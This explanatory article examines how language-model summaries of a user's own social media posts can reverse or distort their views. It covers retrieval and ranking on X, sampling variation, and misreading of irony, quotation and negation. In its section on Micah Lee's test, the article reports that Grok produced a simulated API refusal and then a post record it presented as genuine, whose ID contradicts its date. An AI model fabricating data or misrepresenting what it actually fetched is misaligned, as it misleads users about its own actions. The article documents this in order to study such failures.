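# Why a language model's summary of a user's own posts can contradict the user's stated views

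## How posts become a summary, and what counts as a contradiction

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and xAI build chatbots and platform features on these models, and people use them to summarize an author's views from a long series of social media posts. Often the author requests the summary. Sometimes the summary reverses the author's position. For example, someone who has argued for nuclear power for years may read that they oppose it.

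A *stance* is a text's or person's position on a question: for, against or neither. A *stated view* is a stance the user has expressed in their own voice, in a post or when asked. A summary contradicts the user when it attributes a stance to them that conflicts with one of their stated views.

### What a language model draws on

Training runs an enormous amount of text through the model and adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). Further training gets it to follow instructions. The finished model generates its answers from its weights and the text supplied with the request, without a stored list of facts or opinions to look up.

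That text is the *context*, which is everything the model receives for one answer, including instructions, fetched posts and the conversation so far. The *prior* is what the model's training makes it likely to say about a topic or a kind of person before it reads the posts. Every answer mixes the two, and they can conflict. In the textbook example from *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026), a factual question follows a line of context that gives London as the capital of France.

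Studies disagree about whether a model follows the text it is given or what it learned in training when the two conflict. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2026) reports that models often ignore context that conflicts with their training. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) argues that the result depends heavily on the set-up, and that earlier studies disagreed because they tested different situations. Its experiment placed a false one-sentence answer before each of 450 factual questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went along with the false sentence 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the models gave their own answer before seeing the false sentence, the figures fell to 85.1% and 84.0%, and the models kept their answers more often on well-known facts than on obscure ones.

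This preprint is by one independent researcher, and its questions concern facts such as who directed a film, but the result is mildly reassuring. If it carries over to opinions, a plain statement in a post, such as "I support new reactors", should usually outweigh what the model expects the author to think. Those expectations can influence the summary more where the posts are vague or silent, or where the model has already told the user what they think earlier in the chat.

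Telling the model to use only the posts probably helps, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will. In Jeripity Venkata's test, an instruction to answer only from the document raised compliance to nearly 100%. *Task Matters* (2025), which used tasks that demand more knowledge, found that models relied on their training when they should have kept to the text, and on the text when they should have ignored it.

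### One request, step by step

Suppose a user types "summarise my views on nuclear power from my posts".

The product first has to interpret the request, including whether "my posts" covers replies and reposts, and whether "nuclear power" covers a complaint about the cost of one plant. A crude search for the word "nuclear" will bring in posts about weapons and miss posts that only name a power station. The form of the answer also matters. *Exploiting contextual information to improve stance detection in informal political discourse* (2026) prints a prompt that turns a forum user's posts into a political profile, with slots for a confidence level and three to five supporting examples. The slot for political leaning accepts "left", "right" or "unknown", so the model can choose "unknown" when a user's posts don't settle the matter. The nuclear power request offers no such option and presupposes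 that there are views to summarise.

The next step, *retrieval*, selects which posts go into the context. An active account can hold thousands of posts, and passing them all to the model takes time and money. In *From Millions of Tweets to Actionable Insights*, Rahimzadeh, Hamzehpour and colleagues (2025) studied a sample of 150 politically active Iranian users who had written about 140,000 political tweets, more than 900 each on average. The researchers cut these to roughly 80 per user before any model wrote a profile. They also found that plain keyword search beat search by similarity of meaning, mainly because stances on politicians depend on exact names. The model can't use posts that retrieval leaves out, which is the main issue with X's account summaries.

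The product then joins the selected posts to the conversation so far and to the *system prompt*, the product operator's standing instructions to the model, which the user usually does not see. In this step, posts can lose their date, the message they were replying to, the picture they were mocking, and sometimes even their author's name. In *The AI Overview isn't a summary*, a 2026 thread on Google's AI developer forum, the user bitu79 complains that Google's AI Overview (the generated text that accompanies search results) merged their posts from separate threads as though several people had written them. Nobody has verified the complaint, but one would expect this sort of error when posts lose their author labels.

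The model's input can also include more than the user's posts. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) describes the template behind "Explain this post", a feature on X that runs on xAI's chatbot Grok. The template combines the post's address with four guidelines on what makes a good answer and a set of formatting rules. Grok can then search X and the web before it returns three one-sentence points, so the original post may be a small part of the context. Instructions can also assign the model a persona, whose tone affects the answer.

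The model then writes the summary one token at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one, appends it to the text, and repeats until the summary is complete. This process doesn't copy from the posts by default. A user's phrase appears intact only if the model happens to generate it again, and "I'd back it if someone deals with the waste" can easily become "supports nuclear power". Early tokens also constrain later ones, so once the summary contains the word "opposes", the next sentence is likely to give a reason for opposing.

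Length limits make this worse. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model at LinkedIn to compress a member's profile and job-search activity into about 150 tokens, and rewarded it when the result helped to predict which jobs the member would apply for. Details that don't help with that prediction use up tokens without increasing the reward. LinkedIn's data are about jobs rather than opinions, but a summary of somebody's politics under a similar limit also has to leave something out, and conditions and exceptions are easy to drop.

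A summary is *faithful* if the posts that the model received support every claim in it. *The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) applies a strict version of much the same standard to text about a user: a claim that goes beyond the evidence counts as unsupported even if it is true of the person. If retrieval returns only three complaints about the cost of one reactor, a faithful summary may still describe a lifelong supporter of nuclear power as a sceptic. A faithfulness check can't catch a bad selection of posts because it tests only the writing step.

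### Why the same request can give different answers

The software usually picks each token at random, weighted by the model's probabilities. This mostly affects only the wording when the posts are clear. But if the posts are muddled and the model gives "supports" a 55% chance and "opposes" 45%, for example, two summaries of the same posts can state opposite views.

A setting called temperature controls the randomness. At zero, the software always takes the most probable token, but a commercial service can still produce different summaries of the same posts. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the remaining variation to how busy the server is. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition matters. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. The number of requests a server handles together can change the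 order in which it adds, and therefore the result for each request. The differences are usually tiny, but they can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen, and all the text after that may differ. Live search adds another source of variation, since a second run may fetch different posts.

A user who asks once sees only one of the model's possible answers, so researchers run the same input several times. Tsirtsis and colleagues ran each of 78 posts through Grok five times, which gave them 1,170 explanatory points to classify.

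### Four outcomes that look alike to the user

Users usually make the same complaint ("that's not what I think"), but it can refer to four different situations. The examples below are invented.

| Outcome | The author's record | The summary |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed view | "Closing those reactors was a mistake. Build more." | "The user opposes nuclear power." |
| Overstated view or dropped condition | "I'd back new reactors if someone deals with the waste." | "The user strongly supports new reactors." |
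| View on a question the author never addressed | Posts about cycling and solar panels | "The user opposes nuclear power." |
| Correct report, different self-description | Old posts against nuclear power; the author has since changed their mind | "The user's posts oppose nuclear power." |

The categories are less clearly separated in practice than in the table. Dropping a condition can amount to reversing a view. For example, someone who would support nuclear reactors once the waste problem is solved, but thinks it never will be, is in practice an opponent, so a summary that lists them as a supporter reverses their position. A view that the summary attributes to the author without any basis in the posts contradicts nothing until the author says what they think. It may turn out to be right by luck, but it is still unfaithful to the posts.

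A summary that correctly reports a user's posts but clashes with how the user now describes themselves is not a model error. This is also an easy excuse for a bad product, and it is valid only when the posts never recorded the user's change of mind. If the user announced the change in a post and retrieval missed it, the summary has reversed a stated view and the product is at fault.

Joseph, Shugars and colleagues (2021), in *(Mis)alignment Between Stance Expressed in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys*, compared tweets by 1,129 Americans with the same people's survey answers on Donald Trump, lockdowns, masks and Covid vaccines. Human readers, not a language model, judged the tweets. With neutral respondents left out, tweets that the readers labelled pro-Trump, anti-mask, anti-vaccine or anti-lockdown matched the tweeter's survey answer more than 90% of the time, so outright reversals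 were rare for those labels. The big gap was among people whose survey answers were neutral, because the readers correctly identified almost none of them.

Part of that gap comes from definitions, since the survey coding counted someone "somewhat likely" to get vaccinated as neutral. Timing also contributed, because people tweeted and answered surveys on different dates. And some tweets don't reveal the person's stance. Many parents who complained about homeschooling during lockdown still supported lockdown as health policy. A summariser that saw only the complaints would struggle to identify that support.

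People also post opinions that differ from what they privately believe. Participants in the survey behind *Silence and Noise* (2026) reported this gap in their social media posts, and on average they agreed that they feel a pull to conform. About 29% said they amplify their true opinions online. A faithful summary of those posts will sound too strong to the people who wrote them.

### How much direct evidence there is

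Reports of a model misstating a user's views in a summary of the user's own posts are anecdotes, like the forum complaint about Google. No known study has measured how often this happens.

The closest thing to a measurement comes from Rahimzadeh and colleagues. Human annotators marked 15 political claims as true, false or impossible to answer for each of 100 Twitter users, based only on the tweets. A model then answered the same questions from a short profile of each user. The best profiles consisted of selected original tweets and scored 0.67 on macro F1, a scale from 0 to 1 that balances missed answers against wrong ones and weights each type of answer equally. Profiles that a model wrote in its own words did worse when GPT-4o answered the questions, but with Gemini 1.5 Flash the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers attribute part of the problem to Western-centred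 training data, which brings foreign connotations to a word like "reformist" in Iranian politics. Profiles produced by a bare instruction to summarise the user's political views, roughly what an ordinary person would type, did clearly worse than those from both of the researchers' own methods, largely because the profiles were too short.

That is useful, but it doesn't measure how often contradictions occur. The score counts both calling a supporter an opponent and missing the support as errors, and some errors come from the model answering the questions rather than from the profile. The tweets are also in Persian, and the models are now old.

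The better measurements come from four related tasks. Tsirtsis and colleagues tested post editing on nine models. The models receive the full text and an instruction to preserve its meaning, so any shift in opinion comes from the rewriting. Their audit of Grok covers post explanation, where the model adds material around somebody's words. Sun and colleagues study writing about a user from three known facts, which is most relevant to views the user never expressed. In *Where Do Test-Time Scaling and Training Fall Short in Individual Stance Prediction?*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) have models predict the stance a Hacker News user will take in a new discussion from that user's earlier comments. This is harder than summarising because the answer may not be in those comments, so its error rates shouldn't be read as error rates for summaries.

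## Account summaries on X: which posts the model sees

In July 2024 X added a "More about this account" button to user profiles that made Grok write a description of the account. Social Media Today reported at the time that only Premium subscribers on desktop could use it, and that the summary covered how long the account had been active, its follower count and its usual topics. The outlet thought the summary could also reveal political leanings, which might help someone make sense of an aggressive reply.

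The reception was lukewarm. TechCrunch's *X launches underwhelming Grok-powered ‘More About This Account’ feature* has its verdict in the title, and Social Media Today expected the novelty to wear off quickly. These are complaints about usefulness, and neither outlet describes a summary that reversed somebody's position. LatestLY's *Grok New Features* reports that xAI later made the profile summaries shorter. (X's similarly named "About this account" panel is a different feature. According to Indicator's *What investigators need to know about X's new “About this account” feature*, it shows things like an account's country and how often it has changed its username.)

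People can also ask Grok about an account. In *Grok in the Wild*, Mei, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) counted more than 7.1 million posts that called on Grok in the last week of August 2025. They found that one of Grok's roles was "Platform Insider", which means supplying information about X and its users.

Neither X nor xAI seems to have published how the profile summary chooses its posts or how often it gets an account's views wrong, but xAI has published a fair amount about the search tool Grok uses to read X.

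### What Grok can fetch from an account

According to xAI's developer documentation, *X Search*, Grok has four search functions. It can search posts by keyword, search them by meaning, look up users, and fetch a single post with the posts above it and the replies below. A developer can restrict the two post searches to particular accounts and dates, but the model decides which functions to call, how often, and with what query.

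This documentation covers the version that developers pay for, and Grok inside X may run with different, though probably similar, settings. A site called elifuzz hosts an unofficial copy of Grok's system prompt from 17 February 2026, titled *grok* (2026), which contains the same four functions with the same names. In that copy, a search returns three posts by default, and the model can raise this to ten at most.

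Ten posts is a small fraction of what most people who called on Grok in Mei and colleagues' sample had written, since more than three quarters of them had posted at least 1,000 times. Grok can search again with different words, so a summary may draw on more than ten posts. In one of xAI's examples, Grok fetched 19 posts to answer a question about what SpaceX had posted on its Starship rocket in a single month. Another sample record shows 44 posts from two calls. Either the developer version has looser limits, or the calls also fetched whole threads, in which every post counts towards the total.

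Cost is a reason to stop fetching posts early. xAI charges developers $5 per 1,000 posts fetched, plus the usual charge for tokens, and advises them to save money by giving the model less to fetch. That price is affordable for a researcher studying one person's thousand posts, but far too high for a free button on every profile. xAI presumably pays less than its customers do, but it still has to pay for the computing.

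### Why a search for a topic ignores stance

In July 2025 the programmer Simon Willison asked Grok 4 for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the Israel–Palestine conflict. Before answering, Grok displayed steps that included a search of X for "from:elonmusk (Israel OR Palestine OR Gaza OR Hamas)" (Willison 2025, *Grok*). xAI later changed Grok's instructions to stop it from consulting Musk's opinions like this, but the query illustrates how keyword search works on one person's account.

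The first part of the query selects the account, and the part in brackets selects posts with at least one of the four words. The query doesn't separate posts that defend Israel from posts that attack it, nor should it, because a search for supportive posts alone would miss the critical ones. But the mix of stances in the results then depends on the author's vocabulary. For example, a search for "nuclear" will make someone look like an opponent if they use that word when they complain but name a particular power station when they approve.

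The query can also change from run to run. Willison mentions that when another user asked the same question, Grok searched for its own earlier statements instead of Musk's and gave the opposite answer. Summaries of a user's own posts can vary for the same reason if the model searches for "nuclear" one time and "energy policy" the next.

Search by meaning was meant to fix the vocabulary problem. It uses embeddings, long lists of numbers that represent texts. A separate model computes a list for each post and one for the query, and texts on similar subjects get similar lists. The search then scores each post by how closely its list matches the query's. The usual score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as arrows. A score of 1 means they point the same way, and 0 means they have nothing in common.

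A simplified version with only two numbers shows what happens to stance. The first number stands for "about nuclear power" and the second for "in favour of it".

- The query "views on nuclear power" is (1, 0).
- A supportive post is (0.9, 0.3).
- An opposed post is (0.9, −0.3).

Both posts score 0.9 / √(0.9² + 0.3²), or about 0.95, so the search ranks them equally. If the model instead searches for "criticism of nuclear power", which is at (0.9, −0.3), the opposed post scores 1 and the supportive one 0.8. The default minimum score in the unofficial copy of Grok's prompt is 0.18, so both posts would still qualify, but the critical posts would come first. If the search returns only three posts, the model may read only critical ones.

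Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers and no single dimension that represents stance, but the toy version shows how a model's expectations could affect a summary before the model reads any posts. If the model expects an environmentalist to oppose nuclear power and searches their posts for criticism of it, it will probably find some.

### Ranking and the cut

An active account may have hundreds of matching posts, so the search must rank them and drop most. Grok's keyword search can use either "Latest", which starts from the newest post, or "Top", which favours popular posts and is the default in the copied prompt.

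X's *Search Recommendations*, a help page about the search box on the site, explains how Top works there. The system gathers about 500 candidate posts, gives each one a score, and keeps the best 50. The formula is:

score = 1 × engagement + 0.5 × health + 0.031 × relevance

Health includes spam reports and rule violations. Relevance includes how well the post matches the query. Within engagement, likes, replies, reposts and quotes each have a weight of 1.0, and photo clicks have a weight of 0.5.

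X doesn't say whether Grok's tool uses the same formula, or what scale the three scores are on. If they all run from 0 to 1, a post that matches the query perfectly gains at most 0.031 over one that doesn't match at all, and a slight difference in popularity can outweigh that. The formula also gives a furious reply the same weight as a like. If somebody's careful post about why they support nuclear power gets three likes, and their complaint about the price of one reactor starts an argument with ninety replies, Top would favour the complaint.

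### An invented sample of forty posts

Suppose a supporter of nuclear power has written 40 posts about it. Thirty read as support. The other ten look like opposition on their own. They include complaints about cost, some sarcasm, and a few posts from before the author changed their mind.

If a summariser reads five of the 40 at random, how often will most of those five be misleading? That requires three, four or five of the ten misleading posts. Writing C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k things from n, the probability is

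[C(10,3) × C(30,2) + C(10,4) × C(30,1) + C(10,5)] / C(40,5) = 58,752 / 658,008 ≈ 8.9%

If the search first ranks posts by replies and narrows the pool to 20, all ten misleading posts stay in because they got the most replies. Half of the pool is then misleading, so five posts drawn at random from it contain a misleading majority exactly 50% of the time.

The table gives the chance of a misleading majority for samples of three, five and ten posts.

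| Posts read | Drawn from all 40 | Drawn from the ranked 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14.9% | 50% |
| 5 | 8.9% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.7% | 33% |

Ten posts can also split five to five, which happens 4% of the time in the middle column and 34% of the time in the last column.

Reading more posts soon eliminates errors due to chance, but it does much less to correct for an unrepresentative pool. Even with ten posts drawn from the 20 ranked ones, the author's real position has a majority in only a third of samples.

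A real search is worse than a random draw in one respect, because it takes the posts at the top of the ranking. If the five most popular posts are all complaints, the same query will return those five every time, and a user who repeats the request to check the answer will be falsely reassured.

However, one post that plainly supports new reactors can outweigh four complaints about cost, because a language model doesn't decide by counting the posts on each side. The model may also recognise jokes. The percentages therefore describe the sample of posts, and the rate of wrong summaries could be a good deal lower.

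### Old posts, missing context and deletions

A change of view can be hard to find in either order. Top can bring back a popular post from years ago, because X lists a post's age as an input to relevance, and relevance has the smallest weight in the formula. Latest does better if the author still writes about the subject. But suppose they posted against nuclear power for years, announced that they had changed their mind, and then stopped writing about it. The announcement is one post against dozens opposing nuclear power. If it was a reply that read "I was wrong about this, and I've come round", a search for "nuclear" won't find it.

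Giving the model each post's date would help it distinguish a change of mind from a contradiction. Suppose a user posted "Nuclear is a dead end" in 2019 and "Build more reactors" in 2025. Without the dates, the user seems to contradict themselves, and the model has to pick a side or call their views mixed.

Tools from other companies may not have the old posts. X lets every developer search the last seven days of posts, but only paying customers can search the full archive, which goes back to 2006. A summary based on the seven-day search can present what annoyed someone this week as their general political views.

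The meaning of a reply can depend on the post above it. "Exactly. Never again." is pro-nuclear in reply to someone who regrets the closure of a reactor, and anti-nuclear in reply to a post about Chernobyl. Grok can fetch the thread to check, but it has to choose to do so for that particular post. xAI's account and date filters don't apply to thread fetches, so the thread also brings other people's posts into the context, and the model has to keep track of who wrote what.

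Images can also be missing. The developer version of Grok doesn't process images unless the developer turns that on, so the model receives a post that says "This is the future they want" without the cartoon it was mocking.

Deletions can distort the sample in two ways. If an author deletes a clarification but leaves up the post that needed it, the search finds only the misleading post. A company that keeps its own copy of X's posts may also go on summarising posts that the author has deleted. X sends notices of deletions and edits so that such companies can update their copies, but receiving them requires Enterprise access.

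Posts can disappear quickly. Mei and colleagues could retrieve only 85% of Grok's replies 48 hours after first collecting them, and they attributed the loss to deletion. In most of the cases they checked, the user's post that had prompted Grok was also gone. People probably delete replies to a chatbot more readily than statements of political belief, so this shouldn't be read as a general deletion rate.

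### Giving the model everything

One solution is to skip the search and put the author's whole archive into the context. Current models accept very long inputs, so a few thousand short posts will often fit. No posts are then left out, which avoids the lopsided pool in the example above.

A model may not use every post it is given equally well. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu et al., 2023) showed that the models of that time answered questions less accurately when the relevant passage was in the middle of a long input than when it was near the beginning or end. If summaries behave the same way, the oldest and newest posts in an archive sorted by date would have an advantage over those in between. But those models are long out of date, and finding one answer is a different task from summing up a person's opinions, so the result can't tell us how large the effect is in account summaries today. Position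 probably matters very little with ten short posts, but it is a greater concern when a single post announcing a change of mind is among two thousand others.

### When the posts arrive damaged or not at all

Unlike in the cases so far, the software sometimes gives the model posts that are incomplete, attributed to the wrong author, or not real.

Discourse, a program that runs many online forums, can send a discussion to a language model for summary. In *Text gets mysteriously reversed in AI Summarization payload*, a thread on Discourse's support forum that was active in January 2026, a user posted the log of a one-sentence test. It showed that the first half of the sentence was sent to the model normally and the second half was sent backwards, letter by letter. The user also reported that Claude Sonnet refused to summarise many discussions because it treated the reversed text as an attempt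 to get around its rules. A summary of only the readable half would be worse than a refusal, because the error would be harder to notice and the summary could leave out conditions, which people tend to put in the second half of a sentence.

The same log contains another fault, which nobody in the thread mentions. Before the real posts, Discourse gives the model a worked example to imitate. In the example, user1 loves Mondays and user2 hates them, but the sample summary reverses their views.

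This mistake also appears in an older log, from the November 2024 support thread *Why Is the "Mondays" Dialogue Showing Up in My Summaries?* In that log, the model did not swap the two users. It is not known whether the mistake has ever caused a reversal in a real summary.

The older thread was about a more visible problem, in which about half of one forum's summaries described the Mondays example instead of the forum's own discussion. The forum's owner noticed that this happened when they hit Anthropic's request limit. Someone replying for Discourse suspected that Anthropic's service was reporting success when it should have reported an error. Anthropic couldn't reproduce the fault, and the thread ends without an explanation. The log records 7,298 tokens of input, far more than the example and instructions would need, so the model probably had the real posts in its context but summarised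 the example instead.

An answer can also fail to identify the user as the author of a post. In *The AI Overview isn't a summary*, bitu79, the user who complained that Google had merged their separate posts, describes a second incident. They pasted a link to their own thread into Google's AI search and asked for an analysis, and the answer cited their post as an independent source. This account is also unverified, and bitu79 admits that they hadn't told the system who they were. The same problem can affect anyone who asks about "my posts", because the model can't identify those posts unless the product supplies that information.

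In the most extreme failure, the model answers about posts it never fetched. In February 2025 Micah Lee, a software engineer, asked Grok for raw data from X's API (the interface programs use to request data from the site) and published the whole conversation as *Grok will share detailed responses from X's API* (2025). The transcript doesn't support Lee's conclusion that Grok would share every detail of the responses it received.

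Lee first asked for Elon Musk's user record. Grok produced one in the correct format, but wrote that it would "mimic" an API response and that some of the counts were approximate. Lee then asked it to request Musk's private likes and show what came back. After stating that it would only model the response, Grok printed a convincing imitation of a server refusal, with an error code and technical headers. When Lee asked whether it had really sent the request, Grok replied that it hadn't and that the output was "a simulated result".

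Grok then printed a record of Musk's latest post, dated 25 February 2025, presented this time as genuine and as proof that Grok could get real data. But the post's ID doesn't match that date. X encodes the time of posting in each ID. Dividing the ID by 2²², dropping the remainder and adding 1,288,834,974,657 gives the time in milliseconds since the start of 1970. For the ID that Grok gave, the result is 1 September 2024, almost six months before the stated date. The wording may well come from a real post that Grok had found, but the ID and the date can't both be right, so at least part of the record was made up or belonged to something else.

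Lee was using Grok 3, and today's Grok has documented search tools that fetch posts. But a model can still produce a plausible summary of an account without reading any of its posts. A statement in its output that it searched is also generated text, so the search record is better evidence. In xAI's developer version, each response includes a log of the searches and a count of the posts they returned. If that count is zero, the summary didn't come from a search of X.

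## Ironic, quoted and negated posts: how a single post is misread

Even if a search returns the right posts, the model can misread them. Researchers have plenty of data on this step, because labelling the stance of single posts is an established task with ready-made test sets. The model labels each post, and researchers count how often its label matches the one people gave.

### How the tests work

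Each test item pairs a text with a *target*, the thing the stance is about. The target can be a noun phrase ("nuclear power") or a claim ("Germany should reopen its reactors"). The possible answers are favour, against and neutral. Neutral includes posts that are off topic or too ambiguous to classify.

*Can Decision Models Understand Stance?* (Li, Ning and colleagues, 2026) tested several recent models on 3,006 English texts and 2,584 Chinese conversations. In the conversations, the model labels the last message and can see the earlier ones. GPT-5.6 matched the reference label on 78.5% of the English texts and 74.7% of the conversations, and Claude Sonnet 5 matched it on 74.8% and 72.5%. The researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning in both, so these scores may understate what the models can do.

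The stronger models get a quarter of posts wrong, but few of their errors are reversals. The table shows the errors on the 2,584 conversations.

| Model | Favour and against swapped | Errors involving neutral |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 35 (1.4%) | 620 (24.0%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 101 (3.9%) | 609 (23.6%) |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 275 (10.6%) | 803 (31.1%) |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 462 (17.9%) | 711 (27.5%) |

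The choice of model therefore matters a great deal. GPT-5.6 cost $3.92 to run on this test and Qwen3.8-Flash about nine cents, so a company that summarises millions of accounts for free has an obvious reason to pick a model that reverses more posts. (The comparison isn't quite even, because GPT-5.6 and Claude received the conversations in batches and the cheaper models got them one at a time.)

### Where the correct answers come from

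Beck, Yazdani and colleagues (2026), in *Contextualized Prompting For Stance Detection On Social Media*, describe how they made their own test set of German tweets about Covid measures. They recruited seven students and trained them on 250 tweets that an expert had labelled. Once the students agreed well enough, each of them labelled 500 more. "Well enough" meant a Krippendorff's alpha above 0.67. Alpha corrects for lucky agreement:

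α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

It is 1 if people always agree and 0 if they do no better than chance.

People often disagree about how to label a text. For *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) independently labelled 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. On average, any two of them gave the same label 98.7% of the time for negative campaigning, 72% for gun control and 53.3% for emotive rhetoric, which is hardly better than tossing a coin. Most of these tasks involve identifying what a text contains rather than which side it takes, and trained coders would probably agree more.

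Nakamura and colleagues also gave the texts to 13 models. The recent ones agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, and they had difficulty with the same texts. In the seven studies where people agreed more, the models matched one person's label about 89% of the time if the other two people agreed, and 66% if they didn't. Rewriting one vague set of instructions more clearly raised agreement (alpha) among the three people from about 0.27 to 0.64. So some apparent model error comes from ambiguity in the post or the question, and a user who types "summarise my views on nuclear power" supplies no labelling rules.

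Another problem with using these tests to judge summaries is that the labels record how a post reads to a stranger, and nobody asks the author what they meant. If every reader misunderstands a post in the same way, the test counts the misreading as correct.

### Angry posts

> "Absolutely sick of the cowards holding up this reactor. Shameful."
>
> Wrong summary: "The user is angry about the new reactor and opposes it."

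*Sentiment*, the positive or negative tone of a text, is a poor guide to stance because people who support something often complain about whoever is in its way. The survey *Stance Detection on Social Media* (2020) compared sentiment and stance in a widely used set of tweets. About 35% of the tweets that favoured their target were positive in tone, but so were about 33% of the tweets against it. The association was weak, with a Cramér's V of 0.12 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association).

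Models have tended to rely on tone. *Mitigating Biases of Large Language Models in Stance Detection* (2024) reports that in most set-ups, the more a model's stance labels depended on sentiment, the worse they were. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (2026) found signs of a similar shortcut in political news. In articles about elections, sentiment had a small but significant effect on the ideology that two untrained models assigned, and no significant effect on the human labels. On strongly partisan topics, the models and the people agreed. This fits the idea that models use tone when the text gives them little else, though the study looked at news articles rather than posts.

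### Irony

Suppose a user posts, "Brilliant idea, closing our cleanest power station in the middle of an energy crisis. Give whoever thought of it a medal." The summary "The user praises the decision to close the nuclear plant" is wrong because the post is ironic.

Language models used to be clearly weak at recognizing irony. In SarcasmBench, a 2024 test described in *Enhancing Sentiment Classification and Irony Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), eleven large language models did worse than older models trained specifically to detect sarcasm.

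Models now differ much more in how well they recognise sarcasm. In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?*, Haman (2026) tested 59 cheap models on invented posts about academic research. On average, the models recognised 52% of the sarcastic criticism and at least 93% of each of the other four kinds of post. For the sarcastic criticism, the middle half of the models ranged from 14% to 92.5%. Haman also collected 500 sarcastic posts that GPT-3.5 Turbo had misread. Gemini 2.5 Flash recognised the sarcasm in all of them, while Llama 3.2 3B, which is small enough to run on an ordinary computer, recognised it in 4%.

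In one of Haman's posts, the writer claims to be "genuinely thrilled" by a study whose result holds "provided participant 12 remains in the sample". Of the 59 models, 47 interpreted this as sincere praise. The wording is positive throughout, so recognizing the irony requires knowing that a finding shouldn't depend on one participant.

The near-perfect scores partly reflect how Haman built the test. The test included a post only if GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 all gave it the same label, which Haman then checked. This excluded irony that the strongest models misread. The test posts also contain the facts that reveal the irony, which real posts often lack. If someone writes "What a great day for the climate" on the day a reactor closes, the model can detect the irony only from the date and whatever information it has about the author.

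### Quoting an opponent

Suppose a user posts, "'Nuclear is a dead end,' says the minister who just signed a coal contract." The summary "The user considers nuclear power a dead end" would be wrong because it attributes the minister's claim to the user.

Philosophers distinguish *using* words to say something from *mentioning* them to talk about the words or whoever said them. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) describes how software that misses this distinction can flag a post as hateful when it quotes a hateful claim to oppose it. People often leave out quotation marks online, which makes the distinction harder to detect.

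A summary can also omit who made a claim, even when the model has read the post correctly. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) examined answers that models gave from a set of documents, and found that the models turned concerns voiced by a source in a news article into plain assertions. When a summary of a user's posts drops the attribution in this way, the reader will assume that the claim is the user's own.

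Reposts are even harder to interpret, because the user may add no words. In an example prompt from Beck and colleagues, both tweets shown under "Other tweets by user" are retweets of other people. Only the letters "RT" and a username mark them as someone else's words. These retweets happen to match the user's own view on masks, but people also retweet posts to mock them.

There seems to be no recent measurement of how often models mistake quotation for endorsement in a user's posts, and I can't usefully guess the rate. The example above is probably easy for a strong model because it has quotation marks and names the speaker. A screenshot of an opponent's post with no comment is probably harder.

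### Negation and double negation

Suppose a user posts about nuclear reactors, "Never thought I'd say it, but I can't see why we shouldn't build more of these." The summary "The user can't see why we should build more reactors" is wrong because it changes "shouldn't" to "should", which reverses the user's view.

The summary drops one "n't" and reverses the view. In a simple sentence each negation flips the stance, so an even number of them leaves support as support, and missing any single one gives the opposite answer. Suppose a model handles each negation correctly with probability p, independently of the others. It gets the final stance right if it misses none of them, or an even number. For n negations the probability of that is

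[1 + (2p − 1)ⁿ] / 2

With p = 0.95, this gives 95% for one negation, 90.5% for two and about 86% for three. Real models don't work through negations one by one, so the formula only illustrates why stacked negatives are riskier.

Double negatives don't always cancel in ordinary speech. "I'm not against nuclear power" is weaker than "I'm for it", so a summary that lists the author as a supporter overstates their view.

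The target can contain a negation too. Someone who agrees that "Germany should not have closed its reactors" opposes the closure and probably favours the reactors. Every model Li and colleagues tested did worse when the target was a claim than when it was a noun phrase. For GPT-5.6, macro-F1 fell from 0.78 to 0.71. The researchers suggest that negations and conditions inside the claims may be the cause, though they didn't test this.

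Search systems have struggled with negation for longer. *NevIR* (Weller, Lawrie and Van Durme, 2023) asked search models to rank two documents that differed only by a negation, and most did no better than chance. *Reproducing NevIR* (2025) found that newer systems had improved.

Chatbot-style models can still be sensitive to how a writer phrases a negation. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that accuracy differed greatly depending on whether the same negation was written as a prefix or as "not". The paper cites an audit by Elkins and Chun (2026) in which open-source models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time under simple negation and 100% under compound negation. Neither experiment used social media posts, so the figures don't transfer to summaries.

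### Short replies

Suppose someone posts, "Only a fool would want another reactor here," and the user replies, "Fool reporting for duty." A summary that says "The user agrees that another reactor would be foolish" would be wrong.

Without the first post, a reader learns nothing about reactors from the reply. But a model that fetches the thread can still misread the reply. *MMDS-Bench* (Ding, He and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,482 replies from X in which both the reply and the post above it contained an image. Twelve models had to classify how each reply related to the post, using seven labels that included "agree", "disagree" and "query". The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 79.9% right.

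For 800 of the pairs, the models also had to explain the post, the reply and the relation between them. Three other models graded the explanations from 1 to 5, and their average grades tracked human grades well. When a model gave the wrong label, it had still mostly explained both messages well, with average grades of 4.51 for the post and 4.24 for the reply, but it got the relation between them wrong, with an average of only 2.20.

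Together, the twelve models labelled 39.6% of the agreeing replies as disagreement, which is the most relevant error for summaries. Ding and colleagues think models fall back on "disagree" when a reply is indirect or ambiguous. Another possible reason is that people often agree with a post by mocking whoever it criticises, and mockery looks hostile.

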